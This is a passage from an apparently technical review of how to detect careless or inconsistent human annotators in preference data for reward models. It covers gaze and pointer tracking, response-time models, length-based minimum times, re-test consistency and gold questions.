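Other recordings show that people tend to spend more time looking at the option they choose. In the image experiment, they looked at the chosen image for an average of 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13 seconds. Gaze measurements that excluded the last place people looked still predicted the choice with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

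*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive data for text. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose topics they wanted to learn about, asked AI models about them and judged the answers. The page recorded the pointer's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking, about ten times a second. Unlike PreferRead, it did not blur the text, so people could read more naturally.

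On 695 side-by-side comparisons, a random forest with the 50 most useful features predicted the worker's choice 64.2% of the time. Models given only the text of the question and answers reached about 55%. The forest's accuracy fell to 62.7% without the webcam data and to 60.9% without the pointer data. Workers were more likely to prefer a response the further they had read into it, a pattern that the forest used and that matches PreferRead.

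These figures are probably too high for new workers. Chang and colleagues selected the 50 features using all the data, including the test data. They do not report a split by worker, and 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks. The instructions also encouraged workers to move the pointer to wherever they were looking, which makes pointer movements more informative than they would be in ordinary labelling.

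Even with that instruction, the pointer followed the eyes closely only on medium and long responses, where workers had to move it to the text box to scroll. On short responses, the two were only weakly related. A requester who logs the pointer on an ordinary page would therefore learn little about how annotators read short texts.

The relation between attention and preference also depends on how researchers measure it. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses (d = 0.20). Their participants saw the responses one after another, and "rejected" refers to the original dataset's labels, which the participants often disagreed with. The preferred responses were also longer, so people could spend more total time on them but less time per word.

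Predicting an annotator's choice is of limited use for quality control, since the annotator has already made it. Both careful and careless annotators may look longer at the response they choose. A mismatch between reading and choice might be more informative, such as a preference for a response the annotator barely opened, but none of these studies tested whether such labels were worse.

Logs of past work seem to be even less useful for predicting an annotator's later choices. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements on Helpful-Harmless items from 32 trained annotators. They gave a language model one to eight of an annotator's earlier judgements and had it predict that person's answer on a new item, with "neutral" as a third option.

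| Information about earlier judgements | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices and spoken explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Choices, logs and explanations | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Adding the logs of clicks and dwell times made the predictions worse on both tasks, whether or not the model also had the explanations. This is compatible with the gains that Chang and colleagues found, because their forest used the worker's behaviour on the comparison it was predicting, while the logs that He and colleagues gave the language model covered only earlier items. Those logs were also long lists of individual events, and He and colleagues think that summaries, such as counts of re-reading, might work better.

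Some research on "gaze" does not record annotators. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved a reward model by adding reading times for each word, but another model had estimated those times from the text. The estimates would be the same whether an annotator read the text carefully or not at all, so they cannot help detect careless labels.

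### Screening workers by how much they read

Chang and colleagues also used reading records to decide whose work to keep. They set two thresholds for each worker, one for how much of the recorded gaze fell on the responses and one for how much of the text the worker had viewed. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one threshold. The researchers then read the summaries workers had written after each conversation and removed 24 people whose summaries were weak or non-committal.

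If all 24 removed workers were among the 39 flagged, which is implied but not explicit in the description, then 15 of the flagged workers (38%) had written acceptable summaries. Some may have read quickly and well, and others may have had a badly calibrated webcam. Automatic removal would have excluded these 15 people from the dataset. The 24 who were removed made up 29% of the workers but did only 9.4% of the tasks, so most of them did few tasks.

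Chang and colleagues later used the data to train eight small language models and had another AI model score them on a ten-point scale. Training on preferences that the forest had predicted from text and pointer features raised the average score by 0.35 points, while training on the workers' actual choices raised it by 0.11. This comparison is biased towards the predictions, because only they came with confidence levels that the training method could use. Adding the webcam data made the forest better at predicting choices but reduced the gain to 0.19 points. The researchers trained no models with the 24 workers' data left in, so the study does not show whether screening by reading improved the result.

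## Response time as a sign of carelessness, difficulty or strong preference

An annotator who chooses between two responses in eight seconds may have read neither, or may have seen at once that one was nonsense. An unusually fast answer counts as a sign of carelessness in quality control, but as a sign of a clear preference in research on decision-making. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people chose between foods faster when they had a strong preference, and thought for longer about risky choices when they were nearly indifferent. A requester who suspects carelessness would delete a fast label, whereas some recent methods for training reward models would count it as especially strong evidence.

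### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists have used the drift-diffusion model since the 1970s to explain quick choices between two options, and it shows how both readings can be right. In this model, a person choosing between A and B keeps a running balance of evidence, which starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. The person chooses A as soon as the balance reaches a, or B as soon as it reaches −a. The boundary a represents caution, because someone with a high boundary waits for more evidence. The drift v is the average speed at which the balance moves towards the preferred option, and it represents the strength of the preference.

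Because the evidence is noisy, the choices of people who stop early mostly reflect noise. Over a time t, the balance moves by v × t on average, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of √t. With a drift v of 2, the preference contributes only 0.02 in the first hundredth of a time unit, while the noise is typically about 0.1. After a full unit, the preference has contributed 2 and the noise about 1.

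Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that follow from these assumptions:

P(choosing the preferred option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 as its input grows. If the person has no preference (v = 0), they choose each option half the time and take a² time units on average. These units are arbitrary until a researcher fits the model to data.

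The formula for choices is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2av. Caution and preference strength affect the choice only through their product, so choices alone cannot separate them. This matches the idea, introduced earlier, that effort multiplies the score gap. Time depends on caution and preference in a different way, as four imaginary annotators show:

| Annotator | Boundary a | Drift v | Mean decision time | Picks the preferred option |
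|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, strong preference | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Careful, weak preference | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 60% |
| Hasty, strong preference | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 94% |
| Hasty, weak preference | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 57% |

The careful annotator with a strong preference and the hasty one with a weak preference take almost exactly the same time, but the first gives a nearly certain label and the second does not do much better than a coin flip. Someone with a boundary of 0.7 who learns nothing from the text (v = 0) also averages 0.49 and is right half the time, so no cut-off on response time could separate these three annotators.

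The times of single decisions also vary widely around the mean. The variance formula in Sawarni and colleagues' paper gives a standard deviation of 0.32 for the careful annotator with the strong preference and 0.40 for the hasty one with the weak preference. One recorded time is therefore poor evidence even of an annotator's average.

A researcher who knew an annotator's mean response time on a pair, and how often the annotator chose A, could solve the two formulas for a and v. But preference datasets usually contain only one answer per annotator per pair, which isn't enough to calculate either figure.

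Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that in this model, choice and response time are statistically independent for a given drift and boundary. If one annotator could judge the same pair many times with the same caution, their fast answers would match their true preference as often as their slow ones. Response time is informative only because caution and preference strength differ between annotators and between pairs.

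### Reading takes longer than deciding

The model covers only the decision, but response time runs from the display of a task to the answer, so it also includes what psychologists call non-decision time. When an annotator compares two texts, most of this non-decision time is spent reading.

In the PreferRead dataset, the prompt and two responses total 356 words on average, which take about 85 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words per minute. The shortest item has 52 words and the longest 825, so reading time ranges from about 12 seconds to more than three minutes. The standard deviation is 225 words, or 54 seconds of reading.

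If one unit of decision time were five seconds, the careful annotator in the table would need 2.4 seconds for a strong preference and 4.9 seconds for a weak one. To measure preference strength, a researcher would have to detect that 2.5-second difference in a total of about a minute and a half. Reading ten extra words takes almost as long. An annotator who reads 200 words per minute instead of 250 takes 21 seconds longer on an average comparison, more than eight times the difference the researcher is looking for.

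Response time can closely follow how much an annotator has to inspect. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025), five people ranked 500 pairs of traffic simulations. They averaged 0.7 seconds when a scene had one vehicle or other road user, 9.8 seconds when it had 20, and 42.1 seconds when it had 80, or roughly half a second per road user. Interpreting these times as preference strength would suggest that people had stronger preferences about scenes with fewer road users, when those scenes simply had less to inspect.

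Response time is less closely related to length for text. In MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues found a typical correlation of 0.47 between text length and time for the same annotator, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in time. They suggest that annotators may skim or skip parts of longer texts. If so, dividing time by word count would overcorrect and make annotators appear careless on longer texts, where skimming is most common.

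### A minimum time based on text length

Although text length can't show how strongly an annotator prefers a response, it can help a requester decide how fast is too fast. A simple minimum is

minimum time = number of words × share of words read × shortest time per word

A minimum reading time can be estimated from the limit of 160 milliseconds per word that de Langis and colleagues used to separate reading from a passing pointer. At that speed, reading all 356 words of an average comparison takes 57 seconds. Average coverage in PreferRead was only about 56% of all words, so a fairer minimum is the 32 seconds needed to read 199 words.

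| Length of comparison | Ordinary reading | Every word at 160 ms | Average coverage at 160 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 words | 12 seconds | 8 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 356 words | 85 seconds | 57 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 825 words | 198 seconds | 132 seconds | 74 seconds |

A fixed cut-off does much worse. A 30-second minimum would flag people who read at an ordinary speed whenever a comparison had fewer than 125 words. It would also accept someone who spent 31 seconds on the longest item, even though reading it all in that time would require a speed of about 1,600 words per minute.

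The 32-second figure is still too strict for automatic rejection, because many honest annotators stop early and cover less than the average. The 160-millisecond limit was also chosen for cleaning pointer data and doesn't measure reading speed. On an ordinary page, a reader can take in several short words at a glance. Using the 10% coverage that de Langis and colleagues required would lower the minimum to about six seconds. An annotator who answers faster than that is unlikely to have really compared 356 words of text. One who takes between six and 32 seconds could be careless, or could be a quick reader with an easy pair.

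A minimum of this kind catches people who click through a batch without reading, and tools that fill in the page as soon as it loads. But some honest work can fall below it. An annotator may have just read the same prompt with a different pair of responses, one response may be in the wrong language, or the two responses may differ in only one sentence. A requester can reduce these false flags by counting only text that is new to the annotator.

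An annotator can pass the minimum response time by leaving the page open for a minute and then answering at random. Someone who reads the prompt and only one response also passes easily, because that is still more than 200 words to read in an average comparison.

Enforcing a minimum time does not solve this problem. Chang and colleagues required workers to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and ask at least three questions. When they grouped the webcam recordings by reading pattern, one group showed people barely reading the response. Some of those recordings may reflect poor eye tracking, but a timer evidently cannot guarantee reading. A timer also removes evidence, because a worker who would have left after 20 seconds now has the same recorded time as someone who needed 90.

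### Using time to measure preference strength

Response times could help researchers train better reward models, because choices reveal little about how strong a strong preference is. In a drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1, doubling the drift from 2 to 4 raises the chance of picking the preferred option from 98.2% to 99.97%, a change that would take a hundred or more choices to notice. The mean decision time, however, falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. For weak preferences, choices are more informative than times. Doubling the drift from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the chance of picking the preferred option from 55% to 60% but shortens the mean time by only 1%.

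Sawarni and colleagues use a convenient consequence of the two formulas. If a choice counts as +1 for A and −1 for B, and the boundary is 1, then

score gap between A and B = mean choice / mean decision time

For the careful annotator with a strong preference, the ratio is 0.96/0.48, or 2, which is the correct drift. For the hasty annotator with a weak preference, it is 0.139/0.487, or 0.29, although the true drift is 0.2. The ratio equals v/a, the drift divided by the boundary, so haste makes a preference look stronger than it is. If annotators differ in caution, the least careful ones appear to have the strongest preferences. If they all had the same boundary, only the scale of the scores would change, which would do no harm.

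The means in this ratio are unknown when each pair has one answer, so Sawarni and colleagues train the reward model in two stages. They first fit a rough reward model to the choices, and predict the mean time for each pair. They then train the final model to minimise the average of

(choice − (actual time − predicted time) × rough gap − new gap × predicted time)²

The middle term makes the result insensitive to small errors in the first stage, a property called Neyman orthogonality. These errors affect the final scores only through their squares and products, so two errors of 10% have an effect of around 1%. For reward models that are linear in the features of the responses, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimates grows exponentially with the size of the true scores if the model learns from choices alone, but only polynomially if it also learns from response times.

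In simulations with 2,000 comparisons, using response times reduced the mean squared error of the scores from 13.1 to 9.3 with a boundary of 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 with a boundary of 2.5. Sawarni and colleagues also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images with human preferences. But they took the "true" scores from an existing reward model and simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model. The experiment therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but it doesn't test whether they do.

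The theory requires all annotators to share one reward function and one boundary, and the researcher to subtract the non-decision time from the response time. Sawarni and colleagues prove that a small error in this subtraction has little effect, but acknowledge that in language tasks the non-decision time may depend on the text. When an annotator compares two long responses, the error would be large, because their reading time can differ from the estimate by far more than the whole decision takes.

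*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) relies on similar assumptions for a different purpose, adapting a reward model to a new type of person from a few examples. It proves that choices alone are not always enough for this and that adding response times solves the problem. The proof fixes everyone's boundary at ½, the value at which the drift-diffusion model's choices match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

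### Annotators with different tastes

Echenique and colleagues drop the assumption that everyone has the same preferences. They want to find the average preference of a group of anonymous annotators, each of whom may answer only once.

Choices alone can give the wrong result. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A with a drift of 1 and 40% prefer B with a drift of 3, and that everyone has a boundary of 1. The average preference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, which favours B. Yet A wins 53% of the choices, so a Bradley–Terry model would score A slightly higher. Annotators who prefer B take 0.33 time units on average, compared with 0.76 for those who prefer A, so response times reveal the difference in strength.

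The estimator that Echenique and colleagues propose multiplies each choice (+1 or −1) by a weight that depends on its time, and averages the results. They prove that this gives the correct average preference for any mixture of tastes, provided that the drift-diffusion model holds and the boundary is known. With a boundary of 1, their formula gives these weights:

| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
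| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 |

An answer at 0.1 therefore counts as much as nine answers at 0.5, or almost 60 answers at 1.0. This weighting makes sense in the model because such fast answers are very rare unless the preference is strong. In a real labelling task, fast answers could also come from people who didn't read. If they click at random, their answers cancel out on average but add a lot of noise. If they always click the response on the left, their answers cancel out only if the page shuffles the positions.

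Careless annotators also distort the estimate of the boundary. Echenique and colleagues calculate it from the fastest answers, assuming everyone has the same boundary. They prove that if boundaries differ, the estimate approaches the lowest one in the group as the data grow. A few annotators with a boundary of 0.7 could eventually pull the estimate down to 0.7 even if everyone else has a boundary of 1. An answer at 0.5 would then get a weight of 0.21 instead of 1.0, so the method would greatly understate the preferences of the careful majority. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as each task type or labelling interface, but this helps only if the hasty annotators are in a group that the researcher can identify.

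Reading time causes a similar problem. Adding even a constant delay to every answer makes their standard boundary estimate grow without limit. They provide a corrected version for a constant delay but leave delays that vary between people to future work. For AI responses, they suggest letting the drift depend on length. That may capture the difficulty of comparing long texts, but it does not remove the time spent reading them.

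Unlike Sawarni and colleagues, these researchers tested their method on response times from real people. The data contain 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward on the same day and a larger one after a delay of one day to one year. The researchers first estimated each person's preferences from their own choices and averaged the results. They then tried to recover this average from anonymous samples. Using 5,000 choices with response times, they came within about 3.6 degrees of the correct direction, compared with about 6.5 degrees using choices alone.

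This is a real improvement, but both estimates were already close. The task also suits the model unusually well, because each option is an amount and a date. People can read that in a moment, so most of the recorded time could be spent deciding.

### Comparing times only with similar times

*ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, makes weaker assumptions than methods that use a formula to convert response times into preference strengths. It assumes only that, among similar comparisons by the same annotator, a faster answer tends to mean a stronger preference. The method groups comparisons, for example by annotator and text length, and uses only the order of the times within each group.

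Suppose that an annotator took 20 seconds over one comparison and 40 seconds over another of similar length. Let g₁ be the reward model's score gap in favour of the chosen response in the faster comparison, and g₂ the gap in the slower one. Training raises the probability

exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)

This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. The 1 in each denominator stands for a score of zero, which is ranked last and so pushes both gaps to be positive. The probability is 0.49 when the faster comparison has a gap of 2 and the slower one has a gap of 1, and 0.22 when the gaps are swapped. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry, so the method can also use labels without times.

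Whether response times improve accuracy can depend on how they are grouped. Kaufmann and colleagues ran simulations with 50 training comparisons in five groups, each with its own working speed. When they generated choices and times separately, with random error in both, accuracy on new comparisons was 76.9% without times, 80.8% with times ranked within each group, and 71.0% with all times ranked together. When the data came from a drift-diffusion model, whose times are noisier, ranking within groups improved accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

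Grouping by annotator removes stable differences in speed, but not changes during a session. Kaufmann and colleagues list fatigue, boredom, experience and pay among the things that affect response times. They also cite research showing that people sometimes take longer when they value both options highly, and may deliberately change their timing when others draw conclusions from it. An annotator who speeds up out of boredom halfway through a session would appear to have developed stronger preferences.

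### The test on MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues then tested the method on MultiPref, which has real response times from 227 annotators. They removed comparisons with very long texts, leaving 9,846 of the 10,461, and set aside 2,000 for testing. For each remaining comparison, they picked one of the four annotations at random to imitate an ordinary dataset with one label per comparison. They grouped the comparisons by annotator and into eight bands of text length, then ranked them in pairs by time. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained each version of the reward model 30 times on different splits of the data.

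They compared response time with three other ways of ranking comparisons. One was a random order. Another was the strength that annotators had stated, "clear" or "slight". The last was agreement between the four annotators:

agreement = (clear for − clear against + 0.5 × (slight for − slight against)) / number of annotations

Here "for" means in favour of the response that the group preferred overall. If two annotators clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the agreement is 0.5.

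The main test was RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models with material from outside MultiPref. The table also includes the original RewardBench.

| How the comparisons were ranked | RewardBench 2 | Change from choices only | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not ranked (choices only) | 52.6% | – | 78.4% |
| Random order | 47.7% | −4.9 points | 76.3% |
| Response time | 47.2% | −5.4 points | 74.0% |
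| Stated strength | 53.2% | +0.6 points | 79.2% |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6% | +3.0 points | 80.0% |

A reward model trained with response times did worse than one trained on choices alone, and no better than one trained with a random order. Using annotators' stated strength of preference gave a gain small enough to be due to chance. Using agreement between annotators helped on both benchmarks.

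On held-out comparisons from MultiPref itself, using response time gave 72.4% accuracy, a random order gave 72.2%, and choices alone gave 70.9%, so the gain came from the ranking method and not from the times. Training on choices alone for two passes through the data instead of three gave 74.2%, which suggests that the ranking mainly prevented overfitting.

The results with agreement show that the method can work when it has a good measure of preference strength, but agreement is expensive to collect. With it, the reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the baseline on RewardBench 2, but each pair needed four annotations instead of one, which meant 2.8 times as many labels in total. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the same agreement scores as target probabilities in a Bradley–Terry model, the gain was only 0.5 points and could have been chance, so the extra labels were not sufficient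 by themselves.

Kaufmann and colleagues think that response time may have failed because MultiPref's annotation form was long. The recorded time covers choosing a response, rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stating the strength of the preference and giving reasons. An annotator with a strong preference might choose quickly and then spend a minute explaining why.

This explanation is plausible, but MultiPref has only one time per annotation, which isn't enough to confirm it. The researchers did measure the correlation between time and agreement, using agreement as a stand-in for true preference strength. Across the whole dataset, it was −0.05. Faster answers went with more agreement, as decision research predicts, but the relation was extremely weak. Within a single annotator's answers, the correlation was typically −0.08, and it returned to −0.05 when the researchers also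 grouped by text length. Part of the correlation therefore came from length, since longer texts took more time and produced slightly less agreement. A simpler form would remove the time spent on extra questions but not the time spent reading.

One result is also consistent with treating fast responses as a sign of carelessness. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked response times without grouping them by annotator or text length, the reward model did worse on MultiPref's own test comparisons than it did with a random order. They suggest that some annotators may have been consistently fast and careless, so the method treated their poor labels as strong preferences. They also suggest that the method may have treated all comparisons of long texts as weak preferences. They did not test which explanation was right.

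A method could combine both readings by setting a minimum response time based on the length of the text. It would treat faster answers as suspect and rank only the rest by response time, as evidence of preference strength. None of the three methods does this, so each would tend to treat a label given after two seconds as the clearest preference in its group.

### Which preference datasets record times

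Echenique and colleagues write that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times. That is too broad as a statement about public data, because at least three datasets have timing information:

| Dataset | Comparisons | What it times | Main problem for measuring decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461, with four annotations each | The whole annotation | Includes ratings, stated strength and reasons |
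| PreferRead | 1,000, with three annotations each | Reading, down to single words | Blurred text slows reading |
| IFLLM (Chang and colleagues) | 695 side by side | Pointer and gaze position, about ten times a second | Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation |

They are right that the data they need are scarce. Their method requires knowing how long the decision took, and none of these datasets records that separately from reading time. PreferRead comes closest, since a researcher could subtract the time spent first reading the prompt and both responses from the total. But people weigh the options while they read, so the remainder would not be a clean measure of decision time.

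*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, points out that response times can often be recovered from ordinary time stamps, so other datasets may contain usable times even if nobody collected them for this purpose. If a platform saves the time of each submission, the gap between two submissions is the most time an annotator can have spent on the second task. This upper limit is enough to apply a minimum time, because a four-second gap before the submission of a 500-word comparison is suspicious however the annotator spent it. It is much less useful for measuring preference strength, since a long gap may include a break.

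To distinguish the explanations for a fast or slow answer, a developer could record several timestamps per task: when the text appears, when the annotator first clicks a preference, when they change it and when they submit. These would separate the time spent on the choice from the time spent on the ratings and written reasons. Recording when the annotator switches windows would help to remove interruptions. MultiPref shows why, even with these records, a developer should test the times against agreement between annotators before giving fast answers more weight.

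## Carelessness, unstable preferences and sincere disagreement

Even attentive annotators may have no settled preference, so they can answer the same question differently the second time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. They gave identical pairs the maximum rating 46 out of 48 times, so they were evidently reading. But when they saw ordinary pairs again after a delay, in reverse order, they repeated their exact overall rating in only 16 of 24 cases. The average change was 0.33 points, which implies that each of the eight changed ratings moved by one point.

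A one-point shift does little harm on a rating scale, but a similar shift can reverse a choice between two responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, so they had good reason to hold a view. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. Random answers would have matched about 41% of the time, since people could also answer "about the same". The rate was 74% where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, although the sample is so small that this gap could be due to chance.

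### From no opinion to a firm one

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types by how much they reveal about a person's preferences. They applied the scheme to 44 cases from PRISM in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart.

| Type | What lies behind the label | Cases | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view, but the page requires an answer | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
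| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet firm | 1 | Train on it |

Four checks have been proposed to separate these types of response. A requester can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or compare an annotator's answers to several items about the same value. Changed answers to a repeated item suggest a non-attitude, sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference, and sensitivity to order suggests that the annotator is taking shortcuts.

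The counts in the table depend heavily on judgement. The researchers classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not imagine what preference anyone would have about them. But an annotator who dragged the slider without looking would produce the same scores. In one of the four artifact cases, the AI had repeated the user's message, and the annotator scored this 1 once and 47 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that the annotator had not read the reply before giving it 47, and they might have been able to confirm this from a log of activity on the page. They also matched replies without considering the earlier conversation, so the same reply may have deserved different scores in different contexts.

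One test of the effect of wording used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. One researcher judged that three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

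### What happened when inconsistent annotators were removed

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators affect the final labels. Nobody in *PluriHarms* rated the same request twice, so they used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the annotator's ratings

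A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, drew panels of five at random, and classified a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority classification for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by over 13 points.

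The 13.19 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, with the more consistent half rating requests as more harmful. If the halves contributed equally, removing one would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. According to an appendix, 17 requests changed classification when panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. Panels drawn from a random half of the annotators would also change some close classifications, and these counts are not compared with that baseline.

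The measure may penalise careful judgement. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy requests at 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, and another rates them all between 85 and 95. If both annotators' ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the first will have a much higher ratio, but may just be distinguishing mild requests from serious ones. In their own wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate a request for pupils' personal details as more harmful than one about how a school records grades, a distinction that raises the variance within the privacy theme. Annotators who judge each request on its details might also give lower ratings on average than those who react to the topic, which would explain why the "inconsistent" half was more permissive.

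The dataset's creators interpret its disagreements differently. They found that predictions tailored to individual annotators were more accurate than predictions based on consensus, which would be unlikely if differences between annotators were mostly noise. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering by their measure improves a reward model.

### Unclear questions and inattention

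An annotator may answer inconsistently because the question is ambiguous. "Helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical, and an annotator may apply different meanings on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues largely accept this, since they count poorly designed questions among the causes they want to find. They recommend replacing broad criteria with specific ones, such as accuracy and completeness, and adding examples.

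They also concede that their checks miss an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person's answers are stable but measure something the requester did not intend. To detect this, a requester would have to interview annotators or test whether groups with similar views answer the same item differently.

Another objection is that the annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but they give no rate for those people. Their results by question provide better support. Only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 22% for a pair about software security and 24% for the reactor pair. Two random ratings differ by more than 30 points about half the time, so the 5% on the Goldman Sachs pair implies that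 at most about a tenth of the annotators were rating at random. Random clicking therefore explains only a small part of the inconsistency on the technical pairs. Skimming could explain more, because a glance is enough to recognise a harmless question but not to understand a technical one.

### Why annotators disagree about AI responses

Zhang and colleagues hand-coded samples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to measure the causes of disagreement. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

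| What the disagreement involved | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two refusals that differed in wording or approach | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

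"Errors" refers to mistakes by the AI, which some annotators may have missed and others may have considered minor. Lack of care or skill is most likely to matter in this category, but the category doesn't measure either. The researchers looked at the responses and judged what people could reasonably have disagreed about. If one annotator preferred the shorter response and another clicked at random on the longer one, the case would look like a disagreement about length. The table is therefore good evidence that most disagreements have a reasonable explanation, but it can't be used to determine how many labels were careless.

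Agreement also depends on the topic. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts from a pool of 16 judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. The experts all came from one pool, so differences in diligence probably don't explain the gap.

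People can express inconsistent preferences when the form of the question changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each annotator's direct preferences with those implied by the same person's separate ratings of the two responses. These matched on 60% of items, barely more than the 59% agreement between two different annotators in the direct comparison. Opposite preferences were less common within one person (12%) than between two people (19%). The rest of the mismatches within one person involved a tie in one of the formats.

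Harvey and colleagues point out that high agreement can come from a shared misreading of the concept. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with each other more than people did, and saw this as a possible sign of shared bias.

### Three explanations for an even split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single forced choices cannot separate the main explanations for disagreement. Suppose that annotators divide equally between two responses:

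| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person changes answer when asked again | "No preference" chosen, if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If a requester collects only one forced choice per person, all three situations produce identical data. Asking each person the same question again identifies firm disagreement, because people who firmly disagree contradict each other more often than they contradict themselves. In the proof, the difference between these two rates is exactly half of the lasting disagreement. Adding a "no preference" option separates people who have no view from people who waver. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed the results only on simulated data.

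Careless guessing produces the same pattern of answers as wavering, unless the annotator clicks "no preference" to finish sooner. It may therefore be impossible to tell from answers alone whether an annotator didn't read the responses or read them and couldn't decide. A log of their behaviour might help if the two kinds of annotator act differently on the page.

### Choosing gold questions when preferences differ

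Gold questions avoid this problem if the requester can find pairs with a clear answer. To do so, Liu, Cai and colleagues run a reward model on the unlabelled pairs and calculate

certainty = |predicted probability of preferring A − 1/2|

The pairs where the reward model is most certain become candidates, and human experts can then remove unsuitable ones. In most of the six datasets tested, the model agreed with human labels on more than 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth.

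The expert review matters because reward models are often confident when people are not. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on MultiPref and found that it gave its preferred response an average probability of 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. Without the review, the requester could penalise annotators for disagreeing with the reward model.

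Liu, Cai and colleagues compared their gold questions with attention checks in an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. For each type of test, they divided the annotators into those who answered every question correctly and those who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in their accuracy on ordinary items when they were divided by gold questions than by attention checks, so gold questions were better at identifying accurate annotators.

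Part of this advantage may come from how they measured accuracy. On a preference dataset, accuracy means agreement with reference labels, and gold questions also measure agreement with a common preference. An annotator with unusual tastes could do badly on both and still pass an attention check, which doesn't depend on taste.

A requester also needs enough gold questions. Someone who guesses on 20% of items gets about 10% of gold questions wrong, so they have a 35% chance of answering all of ten gold questions correctly but only a 0.5% chance of answering all of 50 correctly. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred, partly because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

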